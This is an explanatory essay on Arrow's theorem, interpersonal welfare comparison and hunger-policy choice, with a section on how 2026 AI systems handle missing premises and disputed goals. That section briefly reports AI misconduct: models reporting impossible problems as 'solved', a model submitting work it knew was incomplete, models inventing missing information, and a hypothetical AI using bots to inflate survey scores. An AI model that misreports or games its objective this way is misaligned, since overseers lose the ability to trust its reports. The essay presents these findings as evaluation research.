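Arrow proved that when at least two people, but not infinitely many, rank three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The conditions look mild, and a rule can easily meet four of them. Majority voting violates only social ordering, and a rule that always copies the minister's ranking violates only non-dictatorship. Arrow called the conditions "value judgments" rather than self-evident truths, and said that some of them are inappropriate for some decisions.

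### Why the conditions conflict

One proof of the theorem shows that the other four conditions give one person all the power. A group is decisive if the social ranking must follow its members whenever they agree on how to rank two options, even if everyone else disagrees. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive.

We can split any decisive group in two, giving one part the churchgoers' ranking and the other the traders' ranking, and give everyone outside the group the farmers' ranking. Both parts of the group prefer cash to research, so the social ranking must put cash above research. If it also puts relief above research, the churchgoers prevail alone, since everyone else prefers research to relief. If it does not put relief above research, relief must come below cash, and the traders prevail alone, since everyone else prefers relief to cash.

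A part of the public that prevails alone on one pair of options also prevails on every other pair. Suppose the churchgoers prevailed on relief over research, and they now rank relief first, research second and cash third, while everyone else puts research first. Relief still ranks above research, because nobody has changed their mind about that pair. Research ranks above cash, because everyone prefers it. Relief therefore ranks above cash, even if everyone except the churchgoers prefers cash to relief. By independence, views about research can't affect that result, so relief ranks above cash whenever the churchgoers prefer it. The same reasoning extends to every other pair.

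The churchgoers are now a smaller decisive group, and we can split them again. If we keep splitting, we eventually reach a decisive group with only one member, and that person is a dictator.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) states that a rule that works for all combinations of rankings and meets the Pareto, non-dictatorship and independence conditions must sometimes violate transitivity, the requirement that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Condorcet's cycle under majority voting is therefore one example of a problem that all such rules share.

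### The dispute over independence

Critics most often want to drop the independence condition. The best-known rule that drops it is the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. If each group in the cycle above counts as one voter, all three policies tie with six points.

Suppose the traders come to prefer relief to research, but still like cash best. Relief then has seven points, cash six and research five. Relief now beats cash even though no group has changed how it ranks the two, which violates independence. The traders also have a reason to lie, because they can restore the tie by pretending that they still rank relief last. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that he had designed his method for honest people.

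The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that the "irrelevant" options are often relevant. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would rule out using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide between George W. Bush and Al Gore, although Nader was on the ballot. Iain McLean, also a political scientist, replies that dropping the condition invites "gross manipulability". Someone who ranks research between cash and relief may prefer cash to relief more strongly than someone who ranks relief directly below cash, but voters can misreport their rankings to exaggerate that preference.

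### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow proved that no rule meets the conditions for every set of preferences, but majority voting handles many sets without trouble. If the farmers came to share the traders' ranking, for instance, majority voting would put cash first, research second and relief last. The American political scientist William Riker's reading of the theorem therefore goes too far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he took it as a proof that populist democracy is impossible and the "will of the people" is an illusion.

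How often cycles arise depends on the issue. Amartya Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), observes that majority voting does worst when people are dividing a cake and each cares only about their own slice. For example, if three provinces vote this way on how to share $12 million, an even split loses to a plan that gives two of them $6 million each. That plan loses to one that gives $7 million to one of the two and $5 million to the province left out. Whatever the division, two provinces can gain by taking from the third.

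Nearly all voters may be angry at a government that lets a famine happen. Sen thought this was one reason no famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy. If he is right, the public may agree most about preventing famine and least about how to divide a farm budget.

The theorem also does not show whether any ranking is morally correct. If there is a correct way to weigh present hunger against future hunger, one of the three groups may have the better ranking, even though no vote would identify it. The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings, which omit how strongly people prefer one option to another. The churchgoers' ranking is the same whether they think cash is nearly as good as relief or a disaster.

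### Options along a single line

The Scottish economist Duncan Black found a pattern of preferences that rules out cycles. The policies can be arranged on a line by how soon they feed people, with relief first, then cash, then research. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite on this line and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences on the same line, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking. The top choice is the favourite of the median voter, the person whose favourite is in the middle when all the voters' favourites are put in order along the line.

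The farmers break this pattern because they prefer relief, at the far end of the line, to cash, which is next to their favourite. Rearranging the line doesn't help, because the three rankings in a Condorcet cycle do not fit any line (Morreau 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). If three options fit a line, the middle one can't be anybody's last choice, but in a cycle every option is last for somebody. If the farmers instead ranked research first, cash second and relief third, cash would beat both rivals by two to one.

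Whether people's preferences have this shape is a question of fact, and some evidence suggests that public deliberation can bring them closer to it. But a government that relies on Black's result also makes two value judgements. It treats the median voter's favourite policy as fair, however badly it turns out for people at either end, and it accepts having no rule for a public whose concerns do not fit on one line. The farmers, for example, also care about the price of their grain. Sen points out that real electorates would often violate even the weakest conditions that guarantee consistent majorities. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng makes a more basic objection in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, that questions of distribution require us to compare how much different people gain and lose.

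### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Arrow excluded such comparisons because he thought they had no meaning. He was following a consensus that the British economist Lionel Robbins had helped to create in the 1930s by arguing that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

Sen rebuilt Arrow's framework so that a rule could use numbers for each person's welfare as well as rankings. He found that Arrow's impossibility remains if those numbers can't be compared between people. A labourer may report that moving from research to cash is worth three times as much to her as moving from cash to relief, and a merchant may report the opposite, but nobody can add their reports without knowing how her units compare with his. The impossibility disappears once welfare can be compared between people, and it can be enough to know who is worse off without knowing by how much.

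School-style grades have the same weakness. If everyone grades each policy as good, acceptable or terrible, a rule that ranks policies by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left out this possibility. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grades may carry no more information than rankings if voters mean different things by them, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility result then returns. For example, one voter might call a policy "good" if it prevents starvation, and another only if it also raises wages.

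Robbins's doubt seems exaggerated for ordinary cases. John Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) gives the example of someone who has a spare concert ticket and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi admits that we make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but says that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. Sen adds that we can be sure Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost, without measuring everyone's feelings exactly.

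The harder question for Sen is what to compare. Someone who has been hungry all her life may have learned to expect little and enjoy small things, so her reported satisfaction would make her seem less deprived than she is. Sen prefers to compare people's capability to live well, which includes being able to eat properly and is a better guide to hunger than satisfaction. But somebody still has to decide how much each capability counts, and the argument about calories and iron could start again over that decision.

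### Two rules, two hunger programmes

Suppose the public accepts a single welfare scale from 0 to 100, and a minister can afford one of two plans. Cash grants would go to places officials can easily reach, while food convoys would go mainly to herders in remote hills. The example has three groups of equal size.

| Average welfare | No plan | Cash grants | Food convoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote herders | 10 | 10 | 25 |
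| Farm labourers | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Poor town families | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Sum of the three | 80 | **120** | 100 |
| Worst-off group | 10 | 10 | **25** |

Two ministers who agree about every figure can still choose different policies because their goals differ. One who wants the greatest total welfare picks the cash grants, and one who puts the worst-off first picks the convoys.

Utilitarians favour the first rule, but critics object that it ignores how welfare is distributed. Sen notes that the rule would even give less income to a disabled person who gets less enjoyment from each dollar. The second rule resembles John Rawls's difference principle, which makes the position of the worst-off the main test of a society. Critics can object that this rule would require the minister to choose the convoys even if they raised the herders only from 10 to 11 and did nothing for anyone else.

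Harsanyi observes that the two rules also differ in what must be comparable between people: gains and losses for a total, and levels of welfare for a worst-off-first rule. If the minister's staff had set the herders' starting point 50 points too low, correcting it would add 50 to all the herders' figures. The cash grants would still have the higher total, but the herders would no longer be the worst-off group, so the worst-off-first rule would switch to the cash grants. If the staff had instead measured the herders in units three times too large, correcting the error would triple the herders' original figures. The total-welfare rule would then switch to the convoys, by 150 to 140, while the worst-off-first choice would stay the same.

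### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi tried to show that anyone who accepts a few principles about risk must add up welfare. His argument concerns lotteries, such as a plan with a 70 percent chance of good rains and a 30 percent chance of drought. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three axioms:

1. What is better for each person follows expected utility theory, which values a lottery by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
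2. What is better overall follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

With utility functions u₁ to uₙ for the n people, the overall value of an outcome can then take the form

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where every weight w is positive. Roughly, the third axiom makes overall value depend only on individual utilities. Because both overall value and individual utilities average in the same way over probabilities, the dependence has to be a weighted sum.

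The axioms do not fix the weights, so an analyst who accepts every axiom still has to get them from somewhere else. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that comparisons between people enter Harsanyi's theorem through these weights. If the figures in the table are utilities of the right kind, the cash grants add 40 points over no plan, and the convoys add 15 for the herders and 5 for the labourers. With a weight of w on the herders and 1 on the others, the convoys are better when 15w + 5 is more than 40, or w is above 2⅓.

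Critics also dispute the axioms. The economist Peter Diamond, and later Sen, questioned the second. If two equally hungry families need the same indivisible sack of grain, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, but the two procedures are equally good under a sum that weights the families equally. Greaves cites an objection to the third axiom by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people are authorities on their own tastes but not on the facts. On this view, a plan that everyone favours because of mistaken beliefs about the rains deserves less deference.

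Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that utilities drawn from choices about risk may not measure well-being. A herder may turn down a gamble because the first bag of grain matters far more to her than the second, or because she hates gambling. Greaves replies that "well-being" never had a precise enough meaning to conflict with Harsanyi's measure, so the dispute is largely about words. That reply may justify the scale for a single person, but the choice between the two plans depends on how to compare one person's scale with another's, a separate issue that Greaves puts aside.

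### Whether people accept the comparison

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) tries to find a common unit using only people's rankings. In the simplest case, an extra unit of some good always adds the same amount to a person's utility, however much of everything they already have. If this holds for everyone and the good is maize, we can measure each person's gains in sacks of maize. Caradonna and Raines extend the idea to more abstract units and prove that a planner who uses such a unit and otherwise keeps to Arrow's conditions must add up utilities.

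This answers part of Arrow's complaint, because the comparison now has a definite meaning. But the unit may still be unfair. Counting in sacks treats a sack as worth the same to a merchant with a full store as to a starving labourer, which most people would reject. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their utilities measure what people feel. They also find that several units may fit the same preferences and lead to different social rankings, in which case the planner needs further economic or moral reasons to choose one.

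More computing power would not remove the conflict between Arrow's conditions, because his proof covers every rule, however long it takes to calculate. A very capable analyst could still find out whether a public's preferences form a cycle, or work out that the choice between the cash grants and the convoys depends on whether w is above 2⅓. The analyst could also collect far better evidence about how the herders live, but that evidence would settle the choice only for people who accept a way of turning it into a weight. If people disagree about how to do this, Sen remarks, combining their opinions looks like another problem of social choice.

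Some comparisons have a firmer factual basis. Nearly everyone would accept that a herder whose children are starving is worse off than a town family that sometimes skips a meal. That is enough for people who already put the worst-off first to choose the convoys, but a utilitarian can accept the same comparison and still choose the cash grants.

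## How AI systems handle missing premises and disputed goals

AI systems became much more capable during 2026, so their record gives some evidence of how far capability alone removes the limits on analysis. They improved most on problems where a machine can test the answer.

### Proofs and open-ended work

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proofs in two blog posts, *The Mathocalypse* and *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Each proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks every step.

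Lean provides the definite test that was Simon's first condition for a well-structured problem. But Simon still classed a theorem as ill structured if proving it took a new idea. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI proof uses a completely new construction. Simon's prediction that machines could solve ill-structured problems has therefore come true, at least where a mechanical test exists.

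The proofs refute the claim in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) that current models could not solve a problem requiring insight unless people had already found the answer. But the paper's other objection, which Simon had also faced, still holds: people do much of the work by structuring the problem first. Mathematicians had stated both problems precisely long before any model worked on them, so everyone knew what would count as a solution.

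Models do less well when people have to judge the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The research group Epoch AI gave the same model tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the model met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

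In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an adviser that has to judge its own plans.

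Most of this looks like a gap in skill. The previous version of Fable had averaged 65 percent in October. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video on which an AI did at least as well as a professional rose from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent. Open-ended work of this kind also has a client whose standard a model could learn, such as Epoch's managers, who can say what a chart is for and reject a bad one, whereas ending world hunger has no such client.

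*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that models were better than people at one kind of judgement, choosing which experiments to run. The test used eight problems in AI research. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. The baseline was the best human attempt, drawn from 24 experts, with at least two on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, with a wide margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. This means that it typically matched the lower of the two final scores in less than half the computing time. None of the 540 model solutions classified contained an invented component, and neither did any of the experts' solutions.

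Every problem came with a quick, reliable score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid how the score worked, and the efficiency of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts could see the score when they worked. Opus 5 often guessed what the hidden score measured and built its own test from public data. This can succeed because a hidden score exists, so a guess about it is right or wrong. When an adviser guesses how much a minister should value irrigation, there may be no correct answer.

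TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) call this "problem finding" and consider it ill structured in Simon's sense. They say experienced researchers often find AI weak at it, but they leave open whether that will last.

### Questions with no answer as stated

A good adviser also has to notice when a question lacks information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, mixed with answerable ones. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much medicine to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The benchmark has six kinds of unanswerable question, and the examples below apply them to hunger.

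| Kind of question | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | How much maize does a province need, if nobody gives its population? | The missing figure |
| Underspecified intent | Which plan is best, if the minister gives no time horizon? | Asking the minister |
| False premise | Where did Bengal's merchants hide their vast stocks of rice in 1943? | Correcting the premise |
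| Stale information | How many people are hungry now? | A newer report |
| Unknown answer | How much rice did Bengal hold at the start of 1943? | Records that no longer exist |
| Subjective | How many future years of hunger does one present year outweigh? | Disputed |

Kirichenko and colleagues put some moral dilemmas in the last group and count a definite answer as a failure. Dworkin would object that these dilemmas may have right answers even when people disagree about them. A model's score on them therefore depends partly on a philosophical view that the test cannot verify.

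Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were 24 percent worse on average than the same models without it. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. The researchers suspect that training on problems with clear right answers caused this. An instruction describing when to decline helped both types of model.

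Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define one of these faults exactly. Let P be the premises of a question Q, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers that follow logically from them. If P′ is the same set with one premise removed, that premise was essential when

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

where the bars count the answers. For example, someone who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week runs 540 metres. If the question leaves out the length of a sprint, no total follows, just as x + y = 10 does not fix x.

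Fan, Li and colleagues removed a premise from 582 school maths problems. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, wrote an average of 3,246 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,226 for the intact problems, and declined to answer only 16.5 percent of the time. When the researchers asked R1 only "What is the value of a?", it worked for several minutes and answered 2. GPT-4o, which had no special training in reasoning, wrote about 200 tokens with or without the premise and declined 46.9 percent of the time. However, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined most often, at 55.7 percent, so reasoning training does not always make a model less likely to decline.

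### What newer models do with impossible problems

The best models of 2026 reject many faulty problems. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is sound, while the other has a changed value or assumption that makes it physically impossible. In one impossible problem, a gauge shows the end of a beam sinking when the loads must lift it. They didn't warn the models about the impossible problems, and asked them to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve".

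Of the 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Rejecting impossible problems is partly a separate skill from solving sound ones. GPT-5.5 solved fewer of the 25 sound problems than Claude Opus 4.8 (16 against 19) but rejected far more of the impossible ones (28 against seven).

Three other recent models together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. Eleven of those replies pointed out the flaw and answered a corrected version, but still reported the original problem as solved. A program that reads only the status would miss the correction, though an engineer reading the whole reply would see it. A ministry that reads only the recommended plan and its cost could miss a similar warning.

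The form of the question strongly affects whether a model rejects a flawed problem. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect, Claude Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12. However, three of the four models they retested then solved fewer of the sound problems. Opus 5 was also inconsistent under the original wording, rejecting 23, 26 and 29 in earlier runs. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) similarly reports that Opus 5 rejected all 40 flawed designs when asked only whether they were feasible, but accepted 21 of them when it had to give a full answer.

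These models could often detect the fault but did not always act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that earlier reasoning models also registered internally that a problem had no solution without reporting it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when to ask for help, describes a Claude model that recognised it could not complete a task and submitted its work anyway.

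Missing information is harder to notice than a contradiction. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models handled conflicting instructions far better than missing ones, which they often made up. "End world hunger" is the harder kind of request because it leaves out the deadline, the budget and the standard for success. A model can fill in all three without anyone noticing.

Developers can probably reduce this kind of guessing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that rewarding models for reasoning efficiently made them better at declining underspecified tasks. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model to answer "I don't know" and tested it on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so that it could not score well by always declining.

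A model that has learned to decline questions that lack a premise can ask a minister for a missing time horizon. But if a farmers' union wants a different one, asking both does not settle which time horizon the model should use.

### The AI Economist and the meaning of "solved"

The AI Economist was an attempt to have a machine design economic policy. In *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges* (2026), the computer scientist Richard Socher describes how he and his colleagues built a simulated economy in which some AI agents acted as workers and another acted as a planner who set taxes. The agents trained together by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so the workers and the planner could adapt to each other as tax policy changed.

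The system found tax policies that improved the trade-off between equality and productivity. The researchers first had to choose a single number for the planner to maximise, and they chose equality multiplied by productivity.

This choice can change which tax policy the planner selects, as an invented example shows. Suppose the score is E × P, where E is equality, on a scale where 1 means that everyone has the same income, and P is average income. Under low taxes E is 0.5 and P is 120, so the score is 60. Under high taxes E is 0.7 and P is 90, so the score is 63 and the planner selects high taxes. Somebody who cared less about equality could use Eᵃ × P, with a below 1. The two policies tie when (0.7/0.5)ᵃ = 120/90, which gives a ≈ 0.855, and low taxes score higher when a is below that value. Multiplying E by P sets a at 1, and training inside the simulation can't show whether 1 is the right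 value.

The formula can also favour a result that nobody wants. Suppose a third policy gives everyone an income of 65. Its score is 65, the highest of the three, but if a year's food costs 70, everyone goes hungry. Socher worries about this kind of result, in which everyone is equal and miserable, and about a planner that reaches its target while destroying the environment. In his simpler example, a company tells an AI to maximise customer satisfaction scores, and the AI has a million bots fill in the survey.

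Socher proposes a new profession, "reward engineering", to translate social goals into precise objectives and look for such loopholes in advance. This would help with the policy that starves everyone, because nearly everybody who saw it would agree it was a mistake, and a reward engineer could add a rule that every income must cover food. Choosing a value of a is different, because people who fully understand the formula may still disagree. Socher recognises this and asks who decides what "solved" means when countries, and people within them, disagree. He rejects defining everything in the abstract and prefers to regulate AI one industry at a time, where it affects people's lives. That would make the disputes smaller, but each industry would still have some. In farming, for instance, growers and buyers want different grain prices.

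### How models frame policy problems

Most people who ask an AI about hunger will ask an ordinary question without stating an objective, and the model's answer will reflect some view of what the problem is. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied such answers for climate change. They asked 29 models 64 versions of a question about the best solution, 50 times each, and sorted the replies into 48 topics. They also compared eight families of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a system trained to continue text into an assistant.

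Post-training made the answers more alike. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in large post-trained models as in the smaller original ones. If the original models mentioned it in 10 percent of answers, for example, that increase in the odds would raise the figure to about 83 percent. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became much rarer. Commercial models mostly followed the same pattern but mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more.

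Peter and colleagues repeated the test for poverty and homelessness, which are closer to hunger. The odds of mentioning retraining for workers rose about 11-fold and the odds of mentioning a universal basic income rose about 27-fold, while the odds of mentioning reform of landlords fell about 22-fold. Rittel and Webber argued that a planner who blames poverty on a lack of skills will look for the remedy in education. A model that usually suggests retraining steers its users in the same direction, and millions of people may consult it.

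The experiment probably exaggerates the narrowing of topics. The prompts asked for a "concrete" solution, sometimes in a single sentence, which leaves little room to propose a new economic system. The commercial models were also cheap, fast versions. When Peter and colleagues asked those models to brainstorm first, some of the missing topics reappeared, and a model specialised in climate questions stayed closer to the original range of topics.

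A better model or prompt could therefore list more ways of seeing the problem. But Peter and colleagues accept that a longer list is not always better, because some ideas should drop out, and they ask who should decide which topics are valuable. A model that lists 20 causes of hunger still has to put one of them first.

### Which failures come from the goal

In *Position*, which argues that AI should serve the planet as well as its users, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) matches twelve properties of wicked problems to common assumptions in machine learning. For example, designers of learning systems usually assume that past data resemble the future, that the system can explore by trial and error, and that somebody has fixed the objective. None of these assumptions holds reliably for a national food policy. Pérez-Ortiz also lists existing methods that address parts of most of these difficulties.

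The paper uses Hoppe's grid to sort problems by how well they are understood and how far people agree on the goal. Pointing the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most energy is well understood, and people agree on the goal. Restoring a coral reef also has a widely shared goal, but the causes involved are poorly understood. AI-driven precision farming, which adjusts water, fertiliser and pest control to each part of a field, is poorly understood and its goals are disputed.

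Pérez-Ortiz also gives the main source of each of the twelve properties. Seven, including tipping points and data altered by the AI's own actions, come mostly from poor knowledge of how the system behaves. Two, the lack of a stable objective and conflicting objectives, come mostly from disagreement about goals. The other three come from both. By this count, better models and data could reduce more than half of the difficulties, but someone would have to collect the data, and some of it would not exist until a government acted.

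Precision farming shows the limit of that improvement. If only large farms can afford a system that cuts pesticide use, smallholders may lose their land and some may go hungry, even if the system succeeds in every field it manages. Current evaluations tend to miss this harm because they measure results in the field. A more capable model might forecast how many smallholders would leave and how far food prices would fall, and it could help both sides discuss the result. But whether cheaper food for the towns justifies the loss of those farms is a question about goals. If that question fits AbstentionBench's "subjective" label, a model gets full marks only by declining to settle it.

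## Choosing a policy without a single right answer

A minister who has to spend a budget this year can't avoid choosing a policy, because doing nothing is also a choice. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that reasoning can guide such a choice even when it can't find a best option. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. An option can be maximal without being optimal when some pairs of options are unranked.

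In Sen's example, Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the empty ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but he can't do both. Even after thinking it through as fully as he can, he may be unable to say that either loss is worse, or that they are equally bad. He can still be sure that destroying all of Iraq would be worse than either. Sen also retells the story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. Either haystack was better than starving, so the ass had a good reason to eat, even without a reason to choose one haystack over the other.

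### Three programmes and two goals

Suppose a province can afford one of three programmes, and analysts have scored each from 0 to 10 on two goals. (The scores are invented.)

| Programme | Less hunger this year | Better harvests in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grants | 8 | 6 |
| Irrigation | 5 | 9 |
| Free fertiliser | 4 | 5 |

Free fertiliser scores lower than both other programmes on both goals, so the minister can rule it out whatever the weights. To compare the other two, let w be the weight on this year's hunger and 1 − w the weight on future harvests. Cash grants then score 8w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 2w, and irrigation scores 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w. Cash is better when w is above one half, and irrigation when it is below. The minister began with a vague argument about priorities and now only has to decide whether this year's hunger deserves more than half the weight.

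People can agree on a programme without agreeing on w. If one adviser sets w at 0.6 and another at 0.9, both choose cash. Similarly, one of Manski's wide ranges for the hunger rate could still be enough to decide where to send grain.

The cut-off of one half depends on how the analysts scaled their scores. If they had doubled every score for this year's hunger, cash would win whenever w was above one third. The case against fertiliser is stronger, because fertiliser scores lowest on both goals whatever the scale.

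Analysts can also look for new options. A programme that scored 7 and 8, perhaps by paying villagers cash wages to dig the canals, would beat both cash and irrigation for any w between one third and two thirds. Many people who had disagreed would then support the same plan without changing their values. A more capable analyst, human or machine, could be very useful in finding such options.

Choosing any maximal option is risky when a government chooses repeatedly. The minister might replace cash grants with irrigation, since neither is better, and later replace irrigation with a smaller cash scheme that scores 7 and 5, for the same reason. But the smaller scheme is worse than the original grants on both goals. To avoid this, the minister has to compare each new option with the current one and with those the province has already given up.

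Sen distinguishes two reasons why a pair of options may stay unranked. A gap in a ranking is tentative if more information or thought might close it, and assertive if the reasoning concludes that the options can't be ranked. In the terms used earlier, a tentative gap suggests that the comparison is underdetermined, and an assertive gap suggests that it is indeterminate. In either case, when the decision can't wait, Sen advises picking one of the maximal options, whether they are on a par or incomparable.

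### Ranking without a complete theory

Sen applies this to justice. Adam Smith, Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft would have disagreed about the ideal society. Smith, for example, would probably have given markets more room than Wollstonecraft would. But all three could still agree that slavery had to end. Sen thinks people should likewise look for agreement on what would be an improvement when dealing with famine and global undernourishment.

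He had earlier compared this to measuring mountains. We can tell whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest. A review in La Vie des idées, a French online journal, suggests the reply that people disagree about the standard for justice, whereas everyone knows that mountains are compared by height.

*The Aim of a Theory of Justice* (Boot, 2011) develops this objection. How mountains rank depends on the criterion, so K2 may rank above Everest if climbers judge by difficulty instead of height. Similarly, to say which of two societies is more just, one must know which criteria count and how to rank them when they conflict. A theory of perfect justice such as John Rawls's is meant to supply that ranking. Boot accepts that we can do without a theory when one option is better on every criterion, or when people with different priorities reach the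 same verdict, but he thinks such agreement is often lacking in a divided society.

The objection is right about the list of criteria. Free fertiliser was eliminated because the analysts scored only two goals. If the farmers' union insists on adding farm profits, and fertiliser scores 9 on that goal while cash scores 5 and irrigation 4, fertiliser can no longer be ruled out. So even removing the worst option, which seems neutral, depends on which goals the analysts choose to count.

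Boot's argument is less convincing as a defence of complete theories. He agrees with Sen that some competing demands of justice may be too evenly matched for anyone to rank, in which case any ranking of them would be arbitrary. Rawls's theory gives liberty strict priority over income, but people who reject that priority won't accept the resulting ranking. More people can accept what a partial ranking settles, though it leaves more questions open.

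### Policies that do tolerably well in many futures

The scores in the table also treat the future as known. Lempert, Popper and Bankes designed robust decision making, a RAND Corporation method, for cases where people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely different events are, or how to value the outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) calls this deep uncertainty.

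In robust decision making, a computer generates hundreds to millions of possible futures and tests a proposed plan in each, whereas an ordinary analysis finds the best plan for the future it predicts. Analysts look at where the plan fails, change it, and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values.

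Lempert and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan for the same future. For plan j in future f, judged by value measure m,

regret(j, f) = (best performance of any plan in f) − (performance of j in f)

where m supplies both performances. Suppose a relief agency doesn't know whether traders will bring grain to a district if families have money to spend. The invented figures below are thousands of people fed, with the regret in brackets.

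| Plan | Traders come | Traders stay away | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grants | 100 (0) | 20 (40) | 40 |
| Food convoys | 70 (30) | 60 (0) | 30 |
| Start with cash, switch to convoys if grain prices double | 90 (10) | 50 (10) | 10 |

Whether or not the traders come, the switching plan does almost as well as the best plan. It is adaptive, meaning that it changes in response to what happens, as robust plans often do. An agency that was confident about the traders would still do better with a simpler plan. Cash feeds the most people on average if the chance that traders come is above 75 percent, and convoys do if it is below a third. The switching plan has the highest average in between, so the agency can choose it without knowing the chance precisely.

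In their own demonstration, Lempert and colleagues looked for a policy on economic growth and pollution over the coming century. They judged outcomes by four measures. Two counted only income and lifespan, and two also counted the environment. Each pair had one measure for rich countries and one for the whole world. After rejecting several fixed policies, they arrived at one that sets ten-year pollution targets but relaxes them if they prove too expensive. This policy had low regret in most of 5,000 simulated futures, but it sometimes allowed an environmental disaster that another policy would have prevented. A stricter policy that permitted no near-term increase in emissions had the smallest worst-case regret. Which policy is more robust depends on whether one cares more about results in most futures or in the worst one.

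Water managers have used the method beyond that simple demonstration, to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. In a study that the US government and seven states finished in 2012, RAND researchers tested the river system under thousands of combinations of climate, demand and operating rules. The upstream states failed to deliver the water they owe downstream mainly when average flow fell about 8 percent or more below its historical level and there was also a severe eight-year drought. Saving water on farms and in cities was worthwhile in nearly all the futures that called for action, while some costlier projects could wait for signs that the river was declining. The states could therefore agree on some early steps without agreeing on a climate forecast.

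*Agricultural research spending must increase in light of future uncertainties* (2017) applies a related method to a question that bears more directly on hunger, how much to spend on farm research. It looks for the spending path with the smallest maximum regret, given that research takes a long time to raise harvests. It recommends that spending grow faster until the middle of the century and more slowly after that. The size of the future population matters most among the study's uncertainties, and the recommended path is very close to the one that would feed the world in the most populous scenario.

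### Who chooses the futures and the pass mark

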